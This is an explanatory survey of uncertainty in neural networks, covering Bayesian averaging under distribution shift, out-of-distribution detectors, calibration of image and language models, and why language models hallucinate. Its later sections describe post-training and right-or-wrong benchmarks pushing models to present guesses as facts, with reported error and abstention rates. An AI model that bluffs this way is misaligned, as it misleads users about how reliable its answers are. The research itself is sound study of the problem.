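HMC was also fairly good at detecting images from outside CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random image from another dataset, where guessing would score 0.5. HMC scored 0.857 against CIFAR-100, and the ensemble scored 0.853. HMC scored 0.881 against images of house numbers and the ensemble 0.853, though a specialised detector reached 0.991.

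Surprisingly, HMC was slightly less accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted images, and six points less accurate than the ensemble. On the most heavily pixelated images it got 44% right, compared with 69% for one ordinary network. Approximating the posterior more closely did not help. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers, the plain Langevin method in the table was the most accurate on corrupted images, and a more elaborate version whose predictions were closer to HMC's reached only 76.43%.

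### Dead pixels

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, with a value of zero, so any weight attached to one is multiplied by zero during training. The weight therefore does not affect the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. An HMC sample draws the weight at random from that prior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay pushes it to zero because only the penalty on large weights affects it.

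As a made-up example, suppose noise gives 100 of these dead pixels a value of 0.5, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. A unit connected to them receives nothing extra in the ordinary network, but in the Bayesian network it receives a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. In a linear model, these random amounts would cancel in the average. A ReLU unit keeps the positive amounts and sets the negative ones to zero, so a unit that should output 0 outputs about 0.4 on average, and this error passes to later layers.

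Dead pixels are the simplest case. The same proof covers any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant across the training data, and a version of it covers convolutional networks, which process images in small patches. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian average got much worse, but the ordinary network hardly changed. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

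This also explains why deep ensembles do well under distribution shift. Each member is an ordinary trained network, with its unneeded weights near zero. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG also stay close to ordinary training. All three methods do well under shift partly because they don't reproduce the posterior accurately.

The safety argument depends on plausible weight settings disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs, and in this example they do. But they disagree because of specks in the corner of a legible digit, and averaging their predictions can give a wrong answer where the ordinary network is right. A wrong answer with low confidence might still be harmless if someone checks it, but HMC also did worst on log-likelihood under corruption. Log-likelihood penalizes wrong answers less when confidence is lower, so HMC's lower confidence did not make up for its errors.

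McAllister and colleagues' appeal to rationality does not help either, because no sensible person holds the belief this prior encodes, that the corner of an image should affect the answer by a random amount. Researchers chose the Gaussian prior for convenience, and the exact posterior keeps its assumptions wherever the data do not constrain the weights. In these experiments, then, more faithful Bayesian networks with the usual priors were not safer under distribution shift.

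Cooling was one obvious remedy. At T = 0.01 it helped with some kinds of noise but made other corruptions worse, and the average gain was small. A heavier-tailed prior did not solve the problem either. Izmailov and colleagues had more success with a prior for the first layer's weights that copies the variation in the training inputs:

p(w₁) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a tiny constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only ε and the weights stay near zero. With this prior the Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles, and the gains were largest on noise and on images from other collections. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than one ordinary network. A similar problem can arise in later layers,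 where a unit may output zero for every training image. HMC requires so much computation that the researchers could test only small networks.

The remedy also has a drawback for anyone who wants the network's uncertainty to serve as a warning. It makes the network ignore input directions that never varied in training. That is right for noise in the corners, but the network would also ignore anything important that appeared only in those directions, and its uncertainty would barely change.

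## Can a network detect inputs unlike its training data?

The safety argument depends on a warning when an input is unlike the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to provide that warning directly. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. An input can differ from the training data by belonging to none of the network's classes (semantic shift) or by belonging to one of them but looking different (covariate shift).

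### Scores and false alarms

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar photographs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.7. The unfamiliar photograph has the higher score in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

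A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. For example, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of about 0.98 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 inputs it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A driver would soon learn to ignore them. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision–recall curve, which does depend on the share of alarms that are real.

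Another common measure, FPR@95, is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better, and the detector in the example has an FPR@95 of 10%.

### The main kinds of detector

The simplest detector flags an input when the network's highest softmax probability is low, using the score 1 − maxₖ pₖ. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still rate it highly competitive. It misses Gal and Ghahramani's x\*, where the softmax gives a probability of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it a useful baseline but not a sufficient safety mechanism.

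Energy detectors use the size of the class scores zₖ as well as the gaps between them:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Energy-based detection rejects an input when its energy, E(x) = −log Σ exp(score), is above a threshold. The idea is that familiar inputs tend to produce larger scores, and so lower energies. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, and scores of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.41, although the softmax probabilities are identical. But if an unfamiliar input x\* has scores of 10 and 0, its energy is about −10, and it would be accepted as very familiar.

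A third family measures distance. Just before the class scores, a network computes a list of numbers called features, e(x). The Mahalanobis detector finds the average feature list μ_c for each class c and the covariance Σ of the features around those averages, then computes

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations where the training data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance if it is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second.

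Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The engineer collects example outliers x′ and adds a second term to the loss, weighted by α:

loss = average CE(f(x), y) + α × average CE(f(x′), uniform)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the second term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an even spread gives 2.30, while 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found that it improved detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, presumably because the network had learned to assign low confidence to anything that looked unusual.

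Engineers can instead add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This method works if the engineer knows roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be, which is seldom true on a road.

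Density models don't need class labels. They learn p(x), the probability density of the training inputs, and flag inputs where it is low. However, by 2019 several groups, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, had found that generative models could give images unlike their training data a higher likelihood than images similar to it.

One reason is that a point of high density need not be typical. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image each vary independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. A completely mid-grey image then has the highest density, about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, but it would practically never occur.

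Li and colleagues add that even a perfect p(x) is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and the numerator is unknown. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's centre moves far to the left, it fits the familiar inputs very badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.92 because its density now falls steadily from left to right. They also found that detection on real image features improved as the density model got worse, when they replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis detector, step by step, with one that ignores the data.

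### Intensive-care patients

Most of these tests use images, but *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) used intensive-care records. The researchers trained networks to predict which patients would die in hospital from the first 48 hours of their records. The data covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three types of ensemble, along with two simple density models.

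In one experiment, researchers multiplied a randomly chosen measurement in each record by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most methods became worse at detecting the corrupted records as the values became more extreme, when detection should have become easier. Their AUROC fell well below 0.5, which means the networks were more confident about corrupted records than about real ones. This fits Hein and colleagues' theorem that ReLU networks become more confident far from the training data. The density models, variational inference and one type of ensemble avoided the problem. But variational inference was far worse at predicting deaths, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the Boston data compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network.

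Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy, those with thyroid disorders or those admitted for planned treatment, and then tested whether the methods would flag them. Every method, including the density models, failed on all groups except newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. The danger of these misses depends on whether the networks also predicted less accurately for the missing groups, which a detection score does not measure.

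### Why exact Bayesian inference does not settle it

The advocates of Bayesian deep learning expected plausible networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, tested that expectation without any approximation. As a network becomes infinitely wide, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, for which the posterior has an exact formula. With the priors that common architectures produce, the exact uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, so it was unsuitable for detection. Experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks agreed, according to Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

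A Bayesian model can be more certain about an input far from its training data than about one it was trained on. One example is the model y = wx plus noise, with a single weight w, a prior variance and noise variance of 1, and one training example at x = 10. The posterior variance of w is 1/101, so the variance of the prediction wx is x²/101. That is 0.99 at the training input and 0 at x = 0, where the model has no data, because the prior assumes a line through zero. Applying Bayes' rule correctly therefore doesn't guarantee high uncertainty far from the data. That uncertainty has to come from the prior, and D'Angelo and Henning report that engineers can so far build priors that produce it only for a part of the input space that they specify in advance.

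More training data can also weaken the Bayesian warning. Li and colleagues put a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a point estimate. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right quantity, since unlimited familiar data would eliminate it but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. That is too strong as a general claim, because in the networks with dead pixels, no amount of further data would have narrowed the posterior for the weights attached to those pixels. But the result does suggest that Bayesian detectors should help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) found this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, where Bayesian scores beat the equivalent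 scores from ordinary networks when the training set had 5,000 or fewer images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### Pretraining and the benchmarks

Scores on the standard benchmarks improved, mainly because of pretraining, in which a network learns first from a large general collection of data and then from the engineer's own. An early study, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), found that pretraining at least halved one measure of calibration error on every dataset tested. Li and colleagues credit later work by Stanislav Fort and others with showing that larger networks and more pretraining data reliably improve detection too, because the networks learn a wider range of features. Some of the gain may arise because a network trained on images from all over the internet has probably already seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

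The improvement also depends heavily on the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) took its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. EVA02-L-448, the network that did best on other collections, had an average FPR@95 of 21.2% on those and 65.0% on this one. None of the 21 detectors got below 64.4% with any network.

Errors in the benchmarks can make detectors look worse or better than they are. Cleaning up 11 existing collections lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, according to the same study. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that had put one of the training classes among the "unfamiliar" ones, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Scores can also be too high. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that detectors fitted using unfamiliar examples may only have learned to recognise which dataset an image comes from, so it tests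 them on collections not used in the fitting.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector changes with both the subject matter and the network, so an engineer can't simply pick the winner from a published ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy did not reliably predict how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues had found that accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, so a network can apparently learn to classify shifted images more accurately without becoming better at flagging new ones.

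### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than benchmarks. They include Andrew Gordon Wilson, who had made the case for Bayesian deep learning, and Tim Rudner, who had explained uncertainty estimates to policymakers in the CSET brief. They argue that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either. Distance detectors measure how unusual an input's features are, and softmax detectors measure how uncertain its label is. An input can come from a different distribution from the training data without having unusual features or an uncertain label.

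In one experiment, a network learned to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

One study of networks trained on ImageNet estimated how much of the detection error was avoidable. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. The researchers then gave the Mahalanobis detector only the directions in feature space that best separated the groups. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, so irrelevant features had been obscuring much of the useful information.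 But the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, and an engineer cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, more than 5% of error remained whatever directions were chosen.

Uncertainty about the label can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones, so it is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate, and the AUROC for telling these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received about as much confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks, detectors based on the class scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

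The language example is less convincing. A network trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 90% of the sentence pairs from two other collections as unlike its training data. But one of these collections, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may well have classified those pairs correctly.

### Detecting mistakes instead

That example points to the best reply for defenders of OOD detection, which is that a safety monitor should detect when the network's answer is likely to be wrong, wherever the input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, and that very good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise combine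 the detection of unfamiliar inputs with the detection of ordinary mistakes. Label doubt looks much more sensible by this standard. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) found that complex detectors had no advantage over the plain softmax when judged this way.

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* recommends using detectors for subtle changes in familiar kinds of input, because a network can be relied on only where its training data support it. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, this reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. Li and colleagues prefer networks that cope with such changes, and point out that designers deliberately make predictions insensitive to them. The two approaches may suit different inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that changes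 range from harmless blur to artefacts that make the task impossible, and a system should discard its predictions in the second case.

Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether detectors can recognize inputs unlike a network's training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that common detectors were close to guessing on small changes to ImageNet photographs and reached AUROCs of only about 0.74 to 0.76 on larger changes. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings where networks predict the properties of materials, and the median AUROC of every unsupervised detector was within 0.01 of chance. Declining to predict for the flagged materials removed some large errors, but it closed at most 37% of the gap between declining at random and declining with perfect knowledge of the errors.

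Detection worked better on brain recordings. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector with a threshold on calibrated softmax confidence. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar recordings, the network was 80.7% accurate on those the detector accepted and 69.3% accurate on those the confidence threshold accepted. On familiar recordings alone, accuracy was higher with the confidence threshold, at 83.8% against 80.8%. The paper recommends using both, because low confidence identified difficult familiar recordings and the detector identified unfamiliar ones.

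Both types of monitor would still miss the dog with the cat's features, because the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence and its features look normal.

### Training on noise first

A more recent proposal changes the start of training instead of the detector, by pretraining the network on random noise. Engineers set a network's weights at random before training. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024), a preprint from the South Korean university KAIST, found that a network with these random weights already gives some inputs high confidence, although it has learned nothing. Cheon and Paik suggest that this overconfidence persists through training. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say “I'm Not Sure”*, compares the method to the brain's spontaneous activity before birth.

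The method adds a short warm-up in which the network trains on images of random noise, each with a random label from ten classes. Both the images and the labels change at every step. Since the labels have nothing to do with the images, the network does best by giving every class a probability of 10%. It then trains on real photographs in the usual way. The warm-up has the same target as outlier exposure, an even spread across the classes, with noise as the outlier.

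Cheon and Paik trained fully connected networks with two to six layers of 256 units on 500 to 32,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. In six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs, average confidence differed significantly from accuracy without the warm-up (p < 0.001) but not with it (p = 0.43). The warm-up reduced calibration error at every combination of depth and training-set size, and most for deep networks with little data. When tested on photographs of house numbers, the networks with the warm-up were less confident than those without it, and the AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from CIFAR-10 was significantly higher (p < 0.001 over ten networks).

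These tests compare a network only with the same network trained without the warm-up, so they do not show whether the warm-up does better than temperature scaling or an ensemble. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they did not use standard benchmarks or large networks, though they are confident that the results will carry over. House numbers are also an easy case because they look little like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Nothing in the later training keeps confidence low on images that share features with a familiar class, so there is no obvious reason to expect the method to improve results on dogs for a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

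## Did larger models become calibrated, and why do they still guess?

Cheon and Paik's warm-up is based on the premise that neural networks are normally overconfident, which was a fair description in 2017. That year, Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The modern network was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5% before they applied temperature scaling to reduce it. This was a change from 2005, when a study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

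Guo and colleagues suspected that several changes in how engineers built networks had caused the overconfidence, though they did not claim to have proved it. Calibration got worse with greater depth and width, and with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to make training easier. Weight decay had gone out of fashion, and using less of it also made calibration worse. In one test, calibration kept improving as they added weight decay, well past the point that gave the best accuracy. If networks became less well calibrated as they became more accurate, the need for Bayesian methods, or at least for some correction, would grow every year.

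*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate recent designs were also among the best calibrated, although their designers had concentrated on accuracy. One of these was the Vision Transformer, which uses an architecture first designed for language. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under distribution shift.

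The amount of pretraining did not explain the differences between families. Pretraining one ResNet on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its ECE after temperature scaling at 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters, though they don't know why.

They also asked which of two networks an engineer should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In their example, the more accurate network had a classification error 8 percentage points lower, and the better calibrated one had an ECE 0.9 points lower. Either could abstain for a fixed penalty when its confidence was low. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. Real penalties can be more complicated, but in this case an engineer who cared about safe abstention would have done better to work on accuracy.

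These results removed much of the practical reason for using specialized uncertainty methods. Replacing a 2016 network with a 2021 one improved both accuracy and calibration, and temperature scaling could correct most of the remaining calibration error. A Bayesian method had to improve on that by enough to justify its extra forward passes. Part of the safety argument still stands, because calibration still got worse under shift, and the study didn't test the networks on shifted images from outside ImageNet's classes.

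### Language models before and after post-training

Early language networks also looked well calibrated. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained networks that engineers adapted to tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Both were calibrated on familiar kinds of text without any special method. On unfamiliar kinds, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older designs.

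Models that generate text have an additional reason to be calibrated, because their pretraining minimises the logarithmic score on the next word (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word). Suppose a model gives 90% to one word and 10% to another in contexts where the first word follows 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.76. Probabilities of 70% and 30% would reduce the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes the model towards the true frequencies. An image classifier can fit nearly all of its training labels, after which training no longer keeps it calibrated in this way. This is much less likely to happen to a language model, because many different words can follow the same sentence.

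The best-known evidence on the calibration of large models is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward.

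Newer models could still be better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale.

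*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that size has little effect on the calibration of base models, which have only been pretrained. It grouped answers with the same meaning and checked whether the probability a model gave each meaning matched how often that meaning was correct. Even base models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated.

The type of post-training mattered more. The study compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, the base model fine-tuned to imitate example answers with the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining, and that fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Its training objective is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not reward accurate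 probabilities.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model less calibrated. According to the study's theory, a model is calibrated if it has a distribution over possible answers before it writes its first word. A model that still has to work through the problem may not have that distribution. This matters because many recent models reason at length before they answer.

Post-training can damage calibration badly, but the damage seems mostly repairable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it reports 25.2% on medical questions after imitation training and DPO. The researchers reduced these figures to 7.0% and 5.4% by using a pretrained model as a guide to how confident each model should be, without any labelled answers. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but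 if such a simple adjustment removes most of the error, post-training has probably distorted the model's uncertainty without destroying it.

### Why some errors survive pretraining

A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still state falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is the best it can do. A chatbot normally picks one date and shows it without the probability, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

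Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make errors like this even if their training text contains none. They relate generating statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

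err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_judge is its error rate in the judging test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The formula follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model generates. If the judge wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, and the model is calibrated, then about a tenth of the model's output must also be statements the judge rejects. Each valid statement in that tenth has a probability of at most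 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the tenth must be errors. The factor of 2 is there because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

For questions, the formula uses the number of valid and wrong responses to each one. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, judging whether a date is right is no better than chance, so err_judge is 0.5. The model's error rate on such questions is then at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% minus δ.

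Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text in which people state their birthdays very badly, and its δ would be close to 1.

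Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are this obscure by adapting a result from Alan Turing, who found that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, so with 100 million training examples the bound is 18% minus δ. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or the option to abstain, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

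Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. Both models had the information they needed, so a better model could avoid the error. Models can also repeat errors from their training text.

The theorem applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. By their theorem, though, such a program could not be calibrated as a model of text. A calibrated model, which advocates of uncertainty estimates wanted, will therefore make some false statements unless post-training teaches it to say when it is uncertain.

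### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0, and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models to do well on such tests will produce models that present guesses as facts, as students do in exams.

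"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Guessing at 40% confidence would then score 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. Some human exams also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

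The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, the guessing model wins by 70 points to 60. If each error also deducts 3 points, the guessing model scores −20 and the abstaining model still scores 60.

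Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming, MMLU-Pro for general knowledge and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used strict right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know". Some tests are designed to measure hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the most prominent tests reward guessing.

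Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem. SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that an ideal model answers as many as possible while making few mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper, gives these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
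| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a right answer earned one point and an error lost one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so both would have done better to refuse every question. Gpt-5-thinking-mini was more cautious than o4-mini, but it was right only 46% of the time when it answered, so it still guessed too often under this scoring.

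This account of post-training rests on a proof about incentives and a survey of tests, not on an experiment that trained one model under two marking schemes. Developers have other reasons to produce confident models, since users may prefer a definite answer to a refusal. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their scheme treats all errors alike, even though a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong birthday. They still think it is better to state an arbitrary penalty for mistakes than to leave it unstated.

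### Rewarding honest confidence

Post-training can also reward a model for the confidence it states, an approach that Damani and colleagues pursued in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is the usual mark minus the Brier score:

reward = c − (c − q)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (p − q)², which is highest when q equals p. At p = 0.4, a model that states 40% confidence gets 0.16 on average, while one that states 90% gets −0.09. The highest possible expected reward, p², increases with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

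If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could get the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, but keeping the point for a right answer, causes a similar problem. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would earn −0.27 on average, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence would earn 0.

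There is some evidence that training can repair the effects of DPO on calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared DPO with three other methods and found that DPO produced the worst calibration. The researchers' own method, which fine-tunes the model explicitly for calibration, had the lowest ECE.

However, rewards of this kind require someone to know the right answers. They are therefore easiest to use on exam questions and hardest on open-ended advice, where a model may not carry over what it has learned. A model could also base its stated confidence only on the average difficulty of each type of question, like the forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. It would be calibrated but would not help a user decide which answers to check. Kalai and colleagues add that stated probabilities can sound absurd, as in being 1/365 certain of a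 birthday. They prefer to test behaviour by varying the threshold t and checking whether the model abstains when it should.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has measured this behaviour since 2025 with its own factual questions. Its net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and a refusal leaves the score unchanged, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, reports that only three leading models scored above zero at launch.

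The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, rather than among all responses. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstained, would have a rate of 100%. On the SimpleQA figures above, the rate would be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

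The firm's results from autumn 2026 vary enormously:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, maximum effort) | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, maximum effort) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, high effort) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, high effort) | 4% | October 2026 |

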